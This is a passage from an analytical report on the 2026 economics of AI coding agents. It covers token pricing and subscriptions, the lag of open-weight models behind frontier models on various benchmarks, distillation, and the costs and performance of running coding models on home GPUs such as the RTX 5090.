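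There is also little sign of companies running agents around the clock, as the essay on "tokenized" software imagined. Agents that ran constantly would use a seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Because a few companies buy most of the tokens, this probably holds for the heavy spenders too. The Sunday figures do not rule out long runs on weekday nights.

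### Why prices can fall while bills rise

Three different prices matter here, and they have moved in different ways. The price of a fixed level of ability has collapsed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) follows the list price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4 and finds a fall of about 60-fold in 45 months. That works out at

60^(12/45) ≈ 3

or a threefold fall every year, with the price halving about every eight months. A developer whose needs stayed the same would soon stop worrying about the bill. Coding agents, however, became popular because newer models could do things that GPT-4 could not.

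The newest model has not become cheaper in the same way. In mid-2026 Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, its main competitor. The steepest cuts were to cheaper models. 许 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra by up to 80% in late July, within three days of the Chinese company Moonshot releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore save little.

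News reports often quote an average token price instead, which is easy to misread. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes two indexes. Ramp's, which covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% from a peak of $1.22 per million tokens in late February to about $0.63 by October. Silicon Data's had fallen 54% since late May, to just under $1. Silicon Data's head of research attributes the decline partly to customers switching to open-weight models. Ramp's index excludes those models, so switching cannot directly explain its fall. Ramp also found in September that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI used the platforms that offer open-weight models. Its index more likely fell because of price cuts, more caching and customers moving to OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper models.

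Caching can lower the average price per token even when a user's bill is rising. In the previous section's example, doubling a cached Opus task from 50 steps to 100 more than triples the bill, but the average input price falls from $0.73 to $0.61 per million tokens, with no change in list prices.

What a developer ultimately pays for is a finished task. If a model charges P per token, uses N tokens per attempt and succeeds with probability p, a user who retries until it works pays on average

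P × N / p.

If a model costs a tenth as much per token as another but needs twice as many tokens per attempt and succeeds half as often, each finished task costs 40% as much. If it succeeds only a fifth as often, it saves nothing. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* warns that a cheap model given too hard a task may run for a long time, writing confidently wrong code. The developer also loses the time it takes to notice.

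N depends partly on the user. One large technology company told Gergely that it had switched Claude to a much higher effort setting, even for fairly trivial work, and that this significantly raised the cost per pull request. Across businesses, lower prices and heavier use have recently almost offset each other. Token spending was flat in August and September while use kept growing. In October, AI spending rose 1.65% although the average token price fell 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought nearly 30% more tokens in October than in September.

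### Subscriptions and subsidies

Most individuals who pay for a coding agent start with a flat-rate subscription, which covers use up to an allowance. Beyond that, they have to wait, upgrade or pay by the token. The natural way to judge a plan is to compare its fee with what the allowance would cost at metered rates. If the allowance would cost much more than the fee, the plan is a bargain for the user, but the provider doesn't necessarily lose money on it.

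Take a made-up $200 plan with an allowance worth $1,000 at metered rates. If running the model costs the provider 40% of the metered price and the average subscriber uses half the allowance, the average cost is

0.4 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $200,

so the provider breaks even on running the model, before the cost of training it. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs $400, and the lighter users pay for the difference. Programmers who leave agents running are the subscribers most likely to do this, so providers have a reason to move them to metered billing even if the plan as a whole makes money. GitHub Copilot switched to token-based billing around June 2026, and developers complained. Kharazian describes the frontier models as the AI companies' highest-margin products, which suggests that their metered prices are well above the cost of running them and that a flat-rate plan can be much cheaper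 without a subsidy.

Willems predicted that prices would rise once investors stopped subsidising them. In 2026, metered token prices have mostly fallen, with cuts from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition is one reason, and buyers also seem unwilling to pay more. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, whom 许 quotes, argues from Ramp's data that demand for computing is very sensitive to price and that companies cut back or switch to cheaper models when prices rise.

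The one clear exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. On 16 August it raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase that Mozilla records for an open model. An agent's total bill would rise by less, because output was at most 17% of the cost in Jellyfish's data. At that share, the increase would add between 22% and 61% to a bill if input prices stayed the same, though the share may well be different at DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek had become the most-used provider on the model marketplace OpenRouter two weeks earlier, so it may have raised prices because demand was high. Since anyone can download its weights, other hosting companies can undercut it if its price goes far above their own costs.

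Today's prices may not last. 许 describes a circular flow of money in which the investment firm Coatue funds the company behind Cursor, Cursor spends on Claude tokens, and that revenue supports the value of Coatue's stake in Anthropic. Goldman Sachs estimates that the return on invested capital at five large technology companies has fallen from 40% to 25%, the lowest since its data began in 2016. Investors may eventually demand higher prices.

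It is less clear whether this would widen the gap, as Willems expected it to. Venture capital pays for much of the heaviest buyers' spending, so they would have less to spend if they lost that funding. A volunteer with $20 would still have $20, but it would buy fewer tokens. The long-run fall in prices would also help people who can make do with a fixed level of model ability. If it continued at its past rate, it would undo a doubling of prices in about eight months, though some of the past fall may have depended on investors' money.

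### What an individual could buy

Less than 3% of US households have a paid AI subscription, according to Andreessen Horowitz data cited in *Over 90% of AI spend comes from the top 10% of customers* (Neely, 2026). A developer who spends nothing depends on a free plan with usage limits, a local model if they already have a suitable machine, or a programme that gives maintainers free access.

Those who do pay get at least what their money would buy at metered prices, because a subscription is worth having only if it provides more. The table uses Ramp's October average of about $0.63 per million tokens. It converts tokens to pull requests at the two rates in Jellyfish's data, 7 million tokens per pull request for the median developer and 69 million for the top tenth.

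| Monthly budget | Tokens | Pull requests, median use | Pull requests, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 32 million | 4 or 5 | less than 1 |
| $200 | 320 million | about 45 | 4 or 5 |
| $10,200 (top 1% of firms, per employee) | 16 billion | about 2,300 | about 230 |

The average price reflects the mix of models that businesses buy. A developer who used only Fable at its June list price would spend $20 in fewer than three 50-step tasks, and $200 in 27. With a cheaper mix, $20 covers about one ordinary change a week, and $200 probably covers more changes than one volunteer has time to review. The budget in the bottom row covers far more than any person could review, so a company can use all of it only if agents do most of the checking or the company uses the tokens to serve its customers. Large automated projects are too expensive for either personal budget. At $200 a month, paying for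 the Bun translation would take almost 69 years.

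## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A volunteer who cannot afford a frontier model can use an open-weight one, usually for much less money. The gap in ability depends on the date and the test. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier on a broad index, and other measurements from 2026 range from one to ten months. Open-weight developers have stayed this close with far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic, but they may not be able to continue doing so.

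### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag on a given day as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and put models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. By 3 December, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

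The lag grew by 29 days between those two dates although neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed. An open-weight model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. If a new open-weight leader arrives every P months and is L months behind on arrival, the lag averages

L + P/2.

When a new leading open-weight model comes out every three months, each two months behind the frontier at release, the lag grows to five months before the next release and averages three and a half. People write most about a new open model on release day, when the lag is smallest, so figures from that day understate the average.

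A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored only 14 points below Kimi, at 323, but its lag was 177 days. The best closed score rises in jumps, so a difference of a few points can change the lag considerably. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model was already at 60.

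Ergo was unusually close to the frontier for an American model. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts the usual lag at four to six months for Chinese open-weight models and eight to nine for American ones (Lambert 2026, *Podcast #21*).

All these figures leave out models that a laboratory has built but not released. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Counting from February would add three and a half months to the lag. The public date is the right one for a volunteer competing with ordinary companies, since those companies could not buy the private model either. But the public date understates the lag behind Anthropic and the partners it let in early.

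### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability c for each model, and a difficulty d and slope a for each benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of comparisons on resampled data. If it had needed the higher score outright, the average would have been six months. Raschka's rule is the strict one, so the 93 days are better compared with Epoch's six months than with its four. Either the lag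 shrank during 2026 or the Progress Index is kinder to open-weight models, and there is some evidence for the second explanation.

That evidence comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. Its lag depended heavily on the index. Where the table gives a range, K3 scored between two closed models, and their dates set the ends of the range.

| Index | Lag of Kimi K3 | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
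| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

Raschka measured the lag to the day the weights came out, 11 days after the announcement, but that explains little of the spread in the estimates. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 did very well on those. Epoch's index includes research-level mathematics, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model that was then seven months old. Epoch's figure was preliminary because few results were available.

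The measured gap can change abruptly when an index is revised. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis then published a new version that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and eight closed models ranked above Kimi. Lambert thinks the old version overrated open-weight models. The new one may underrate them for anyone who mainly wants a model for programming, since coding makes up only a quarter of the score.

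The measured lag also depends heavily on whether a test's questions are public. In 2026, analysts used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open-weight models took to pass a given score after a closed model first passed it. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. Lambert, who supports these developers, concedes that the best of them "benchmax a little".

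The private-test estimate of eight to ten months may overstate the gap. People who run private tests often send the questions for open-weight models to an independent hosting company so that the model's developer never sees them, and a badly configured host can make the model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores. The private figure still matters to programmers, because a new bug in a real project resembles a question that no model has been trained on.

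### The lag in coding

Open-weight models catch up fastest on coding tests. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) found that a model from the Chinese company MiniMax matched Claude Opus 4.6 within a month on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub. An open-weight model took three months to match Opus 4.6 on a test of graduate-level science. RedMonk warns that developers usually report these scores themselves and that models may have seen the questions in training. The gap on SWE-bench had also reopened by May, with the closed Opus 4.7 at about 88% and the best open-weight model at about 81%.

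Lambert (2026) offers a reason for the fast catch-up in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Much of a model's training now takes place in *environments*, simulated tasks in which it tries something, gets a score and learns from the result. Code suits this method because GitHub holds a great deal of it and a program can check many answers automatically. The leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and developers a step behind buy the same ones later for much less. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle in accounting, law and healthcare, which have much less public material.

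Open-weight models seem to trail further on long tasks than on short ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models on security work. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, but on long exercises only about as well as one from November 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar weakness on ProgramBench, a long coding test in which the model must work out much of the approach itself. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, suspects that Moonshot's training favours tasks with a clear goal over those that require exploration. If he is right, the one-month lag on SWE-bench is a poor guide to how well an open-weight model would handle a job like the Bun translation.

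Outside coding, the lag is often longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on judging photographs of furniture assembly. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model six months older.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, founder of the company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the lag, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin, 2026). Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date.

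Raschka and Dborin used different indices, so Raschka's figure does not strictly refute the prediction. But Dborin's index had also moved away from the prediction, with eight closed models ahead of the best open-weight model at the end of October.

Dborin doubted the line and repeated the exercise on 18 Artificial Analysis measures. The average lag across them stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the improvement in the headline index came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. On most other measures, the lag grew moderately.

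Extending the straight line past December would also put open-weight models ahead of the frontier, but a narrowing gap is not evidence that they can lead. A month after Dborin, scaling01 instead fitted S-shaped curves to the Chinese and American scores on the same index and found that they crossed in late 2027. On Epoch's index, the trends never crossed.

Extrapolation can also overestimate the lag. From a trend on Epoch's index, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 by November, and Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model that scaling01 rated about equal to Mythos Preview. This comparison again uses different indices, but 11 months now looks too long.

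The most serious evidence that the lag is shrinking is in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that a single continuous trend makes little sense because each benchmark is specific to its period, so they divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each era begins when a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance. Others then work out what it did and close the gap. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first closed model. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

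Three eras are very few points for a trend, and if GPT-5.2 is the starting model, the lag fell by much less than half between the last two. Measuring the lag in months also ignores how often new models appear. Closed laboratories released a frontier model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era, so the lag grew from a little over two releases (8.5 months) to nearly three (4.8 months). By this count, open-weight developers catch up with a given model sooner, but closed laboratories have released more new ones by then.

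Other long-run measurements do not show the lag halving. Epoch's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and then grew. Both sets of data end before the release of Kimi K3, so they may not capture a real reduction in the lag in the second half of 2026.

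### Perpetual catch-up or parity

Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) notes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. Lambert, one of open models' biggest advocates, thinks this talk is overblown. Closed laboratories keep making more valuable tasks possible, and once an open-weight model can do a task cheaply, they have to move on to something harder or lose the revenue. On this view, open-weight models can improve very fast for years without catching up. In February, Lambert thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. After Kimi K3, the estimate fell to three to five months, and by December it was four to six months for Chinese models. These are large changes for a steady state, but every estimate still puts open-weight models behind the frontier.

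Those who expect parity argue that methods leak. Cloutier and colleagues write that "Nothing stays secret forever". Catching up is also cheaper than inventing, because the leader has already shown what works. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert gives reasons why Chinese developers might move past parity and take the lead. Moonshot reports that its K3 model turns computing power into ability about two and a half times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Chinese laboratories have also had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their machines free for training. Lambert thinks K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead, even if they still think it unlikely.

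Open-weight models have already led on individual tests. When DeepSeek R1 came out, it outscored every closed model on the graduate-level science test, according to RedMonk's figures. Google's Gemini jumped ahead a few months later, and open-weight models took almost a year to catch up. To stay level, open-weight developers would have to regularly make advances like Gemini's themselves.

The main obstacle is computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, combined. A smaller laboratory can try to compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the output of their models. Ho doubts that it will invent better methods than the leaders, since testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and the richest laboratories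 can hire the best people. Copying helps, but the richest laboratories can copy too, and a laboratory that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by only 64 days, which suggests that Moonshot was well into developing it before Fable 5.1 came out.

### How much distillation helps

The leading laboratories routinely use distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

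The evidence Ho collected suggests that distillation helps open-weight models but is not enough to explain how close they are to the frontier, so closed laboratories probably could not stop them from keeping up just by policing user accounts. Copying DeepSeek R1's reasoning into smaller models took around four billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distillation reduced the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark, but only a few-fold on graduate-level science. Ho tentatively guesses that the reduction across broad abilities is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

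Distilled models also lose ability as they shrink. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. (This matters for models small enough to run at home, which the next section takes up.)

Lambert gives distillation a smaller role than Anthropic's account implies. Models now learn a great deal by trial and error in environments, and a developer cannot copy that experience by collecting another model's answers. Lambert believes distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to Kimi K3. scaling01 is more suspicious, because Chinese models' scores on the Intelligence Index began rising faster than American ones from about August to October 2025, even though Chinese laboratories have fewer resources. But scaling01 also lists other possible explanations, including training aimed at the benchmark and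 luck.

Nobody outside the laboratories can settle this yet. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before restricting models because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI published research on defences against distillation in autumn 2026. If those defences work and the lag does not grow over the following year, Lambert's view will look much stronger.

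Closed laboratories also get training material that is harder to copy, from people using Claude Code and Codex for real work. The laboratories can learn from where the agents fail, perhaps even by training directly on users' feedback. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed laboratories can dominate. Open-weight models are at a disadvantage here because people can run them privately, which is what makes them attractive, and their developers then receive no data to learn from.

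### Who will keep publishing weights

A company can stop publishing its best weights at any time. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with a promise of open versions eventually. Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases in the spring, then announced in July that its large Qwen 3.8 would be open.

Money is the usual reason for hesitating, since hosting companies can sell an open-weight model without having paid to train it. In April, Lambert expected Chinese laboratories to run into funding trouble first, perhaps before the end of the year, and expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo show no sign of such an effect so far, but on that timetable it would be too early to see one. K3 sold so well at first that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers.

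Developers are looking for ways to keep more of the income from their open-weight models. Moonshot was the only seller of K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before it published the weights. Amazon released Ergo under a licence that requires some users to share revenue. Such licences are becoming common, and Brand calls them "two steps backwards" from the unrestricted licences of 2025. A volunteer may never owe anything under these terms, but the hosting company that sells the volunteer tokens might, and it could pass on the cost. Hosting companies can already charge well above their costs because chips are scarce, so open weights do not yet guarantee cheap tokens.

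In the United States, much of the support for open models came from Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone and benefits from having many customers. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Lambert expected the funding to end. Huang returned within two weeks, but his resignation showed how much that support depended on one person. More money might not be enough. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, thinks the main shortage is talent, and observes that Google DeepMind and Meta have at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite outspending them.

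For now, most leading open-weight models come from China. All 17 Chinese models in RedMonk's survey had downloadable weights, compared with about a third of the 42 American models. In July, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. That makes a sudden reversal less likely, though the government could change its mind if it came to see the models as dangerous.

American restrictions are the other political risk. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect block unlicensed American access. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Lambert thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce, because anyone can copy the model files and another country would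 train a replacement. But he also thinks a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could bring restrictions.

A rule that hosting companies obeyed would hurt everyone who rents open-weight models, even if people with their own machines ignored it. On Raschka's figures, an American developer who had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo on 3 December would have gone from 93 days behind the frontier to 177. The loss would have been larger before Ergo appeared on 1 December.

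## Running a coding model on one's own hardware

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the best ones are far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, the combined capacity of 44 of the largest gaming graphics cards. The models that fit on one card are about a hundredth as large. During 2026 they became good enough for small, well-defined programming jobs, and in October a somewhat larger model running on one gaming card came close to the best open-weight models on a security test. But that card had roughly tripled in price since its launch, so most volunteers who don't already own one would pay less to rent a large open-weight model by the token.

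### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. In bytes, they take up

parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A 35-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter therefore needs 17.5 GB. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card with 32 GB of memory. The table applies the rule to four open-weight models. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it uses SemiAnalysis's total of 176 billion parameters, including 51 billion in a lookup table.

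| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 billion | 352 GB | 88 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 44 |

These are minimum figures. The 35-billion-parameter model is a 22 GB download and used up to 30 GB with long prompts, according to Raschka, in *Using Local Coding Agents*. Part of the difference is working memory. For every token a model has read, it stores some intermediate results in each of its layers so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Akita's *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (2026) gives the size of this store, known as the KV cache, as

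2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens,

where the heads are the parts of each layer that look back over earlier text. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, has 80 layers with eight such heads of size 128, and stores each number in two bytes. That comes to about 0.33 MB per token, or 42 GB for 128,000 tokens, which is more than the 35 GB that its parameters need at four bits.

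A coding agent needs a lot of this memory because its record of the session grows with every step. In Akita's long sessions, agents used between 39,000 and 156,000 tokens. Newer models use this memory more efficiently. Gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090*, a 4-bit version, was built to handle 262,144 tokens on a single 32 GB card.

### Making models fit

*Quantisation* means rounding a model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but the rounding errors can make the model's answers worse. The loss is sometimes small. gittensor-model-hub says its 4-bit version "almost" maintains accuracy. In tests from October 2026, a 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored full marks in all six hard runs (Akita, 2026).

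Other models scored much lower when Akita hosted them than when a provider did. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 86 points to 44.5, and a model with 397 billion parameters fell from 94 to 27. Quantisation is one possible reason, but settings also matter a great deal. Changing the configuration alone raised the speed of GLM 5.3 Flash from 10 tokens per second to 141. Whatever the reason, someone who downloads a model cannot count on getting its published score.

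A *mixture-of-experts* model saves time rather than memory. Its developers divide much of the network into parts called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion at a time, but all 35 billion still have to be in memory, as Couch (2026) notes in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*.

The gain in speed comes from how a model writes. For each token, the machine has to read all the active parameters from memory, so without further tricks the number of tokens per second cannot exceed

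memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters.

The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 13.5 GB at four bits per parameter, can write at most 133 tokens per second on this card. The limit is 19 on a desktop computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip, which reads 256 GB per second. On that computer, Akita measured 7.3 tokens per second from a dense model with 32 billion parameters and about 50 from a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion. Mixture-of-experts models are faster but usually less capable than dense models of the same total size.

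Mixture-of-experts models can also run on a graphics card without enough memory to hold them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would need 44 GB even at two bits per weight, but Akita ran it at 159 tokens per second on a 32 GB card, using software that keeps only the most-used experts on the card. For the same model, NVIDIA suggests a workstation with four professional cards or one of its own DGX machines.

### How far home models trail the frontier

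Epoch AI estimated, from data up to August 2025, that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, had scored 52. The frontier moved quickly in those months, and GPT-5, released the week after Alibaba's model, scored 69.

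Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old.

Mozilla compared models on the Intelligence Index in September 2026. The best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the top model, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scored 23 below. The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the best closed model. Home users therefore trail mostly because their machines are too small to run the largest models, and access to those models' weights does little to help.

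### Tests on programming work

Couch gave each model ten attempts at one small task, which was to find certain lines in a project, move them into a separate function and call that function from the original place. Unit tests checked the results. In December 2025, the three local models that ran comfortably on Couch's laptop, with 14 to 24 billion parameters, failed every time. In April 2026, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each succeeded nine times out of ten.

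The models' ability improved less than those scores suggest. A 30-billion-parameter model had already succeeded seven times in December, but Couch considered it far too slow to use. Much of the change was that the new mixture-of-experts models made this size practical on a laptop. The test is also too narrow to rank good models, since GPT-5.4 succeeded only five times at its minimum thinking setting.

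Gemma 4 was fast enough for interactive work. It generated 53 tokens per second on the laptop, compared with about 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service. It processed its input at about 690 tokens per second, so an agent's first prompt of 5,000 tokens took seven seconds. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of unfamiliar code would take almost two and a half minutes. Couch found it about as usable as Claude Code had been ten months earlier, and good enough for small chores or a flight without internet, but nowhere near as good as Claude Opus 4.6. The laptop had 48 GB of memory, far more than most people's laptops have.

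Raschka tried several local models on five small programming tasks in June 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved four in Qwen-Code, the agent program from its own developer. It solved all five in both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, but a one-task difference is too small to show that those programs are better. The choice of program had a clearer effect on speed. Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as Codex, mostly because it sent more of the session history back to the model. The extra tokens cost almost nothing on a home machine, but the user has to wait for them. Raschka judged such models good enough for many tasks but still used paid models for most daily work.

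Larger jobs expose more of local models' weaknesses. In Akita's *LLM Benchmarks* (August 2026), each model built a complete chat application in Ruby on Rails, a framework for websites, then ran it and reviewed its own work. Claude Fable 5 scored 96 out of 100 and took 46 minutes. Qwen3.8-27B, running on an RTX 5090, scored 51, took 156 minutes and used 37 million tokens. When Akita limited Qwen's context to 64,000 tokens, the model used them all on reading before it wrote any code.

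The local model used the required programming library correctly, which earlier local models had often failed to do. But it wrote no tests and left out the file needed to deploy the application, and the application showed new replies only after the user reloaded the page. The model found all of these faults when it reviewed its own work. Large open-weight models did not have these problems. Kimi K3 scored 95 and GLM 5.3 scored 94, so the poor result reflects the local model's size rather than its open weights.

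The same 27-billion-parameter model looked much better in a test for the Rails Foundation. *Agents on Rails* (Dementyev, Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 48 of 63 attempts, or 76%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 92%, and Claude Sonnet 5, a paid model, in only 70%. Each model attempted 21 tasks three times with the same simple agent. The tasks were single bug fixes, security repairs and small features, each depending on one part of the framework (Ruby on Rails, 2026).

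The two tests probably gave different results because they involved different kinds of work. A volunteer who asks for one bug fix at a time may get nearly as much from a home model as from some paid ones, while someone who wants an agent to build a whole application will have a lot left to do. The agents in the Rails test also used models hosted by a provider, so a quantised copy at home might do worse.

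In August, Akita still ruled out local models for agents working alone. In October, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 91 on an RTX 5090 in a new test of whether models notice security holes planted in an application. The best open-weight models on a rented server with far more memory scored 92.5. Qwen3.8-27B scored 80 on the Strix Halo computer, but at only 7.7 tokens per second. Akita now thought Flash-Next was worth trying for daily programming, though its 159 tokens per second was too slow for Akita's own work.

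Progress was faster than some specialists expected. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from June, in roughly 18 months. In Akita's October test, Flash-Next came within 1.5 points of GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2. But this is one narrow test on which many models score similarly, so the result doesn't settle whether the forecast was right.

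### The cost over three years

The price of the card matters most in this comparison. In January 2026, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described cards like the RTX 5090 as readily available at $2,000. By September, buyers were putting them into AI servers in bulk, and the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The card then disappeared from US online shops, and resellers asked up to $9,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*). In mid-November it was back in stock (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*) at no less than three times its list price, or about $6,000. Prices were falling again by the end of the month, according to Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090*.

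Suppose a volunteer gives an agent jobs as large as Akita's chat application. HomelabPicks' *Best GPU for Local LLMs in 2026* lists the card's power as 575 watts, so a 156-minute job uses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours. That costs 27 cents at an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same job costs $2.59 in tokens on GLM 5.3 and $6.14 on Kimi K3, by Akita's figures. The table also assumes that one job a week fits within a $20 subscription and that one a day needs a $200 plan.

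| Option | Score on Akita's August test | Three years, one job a week | Three years, one job a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $6,000, with Qwen3.8-27B | 51 | $6,042 | $6,295 |
| GLM 5.3, paid by the token | 94 | $404 | $2,836 |
| Kimi K3, paid by the token | 95 | $958 | $6,723 |
| Subscription to a frontier model | 91 to 96 | $720 | $7,200 |

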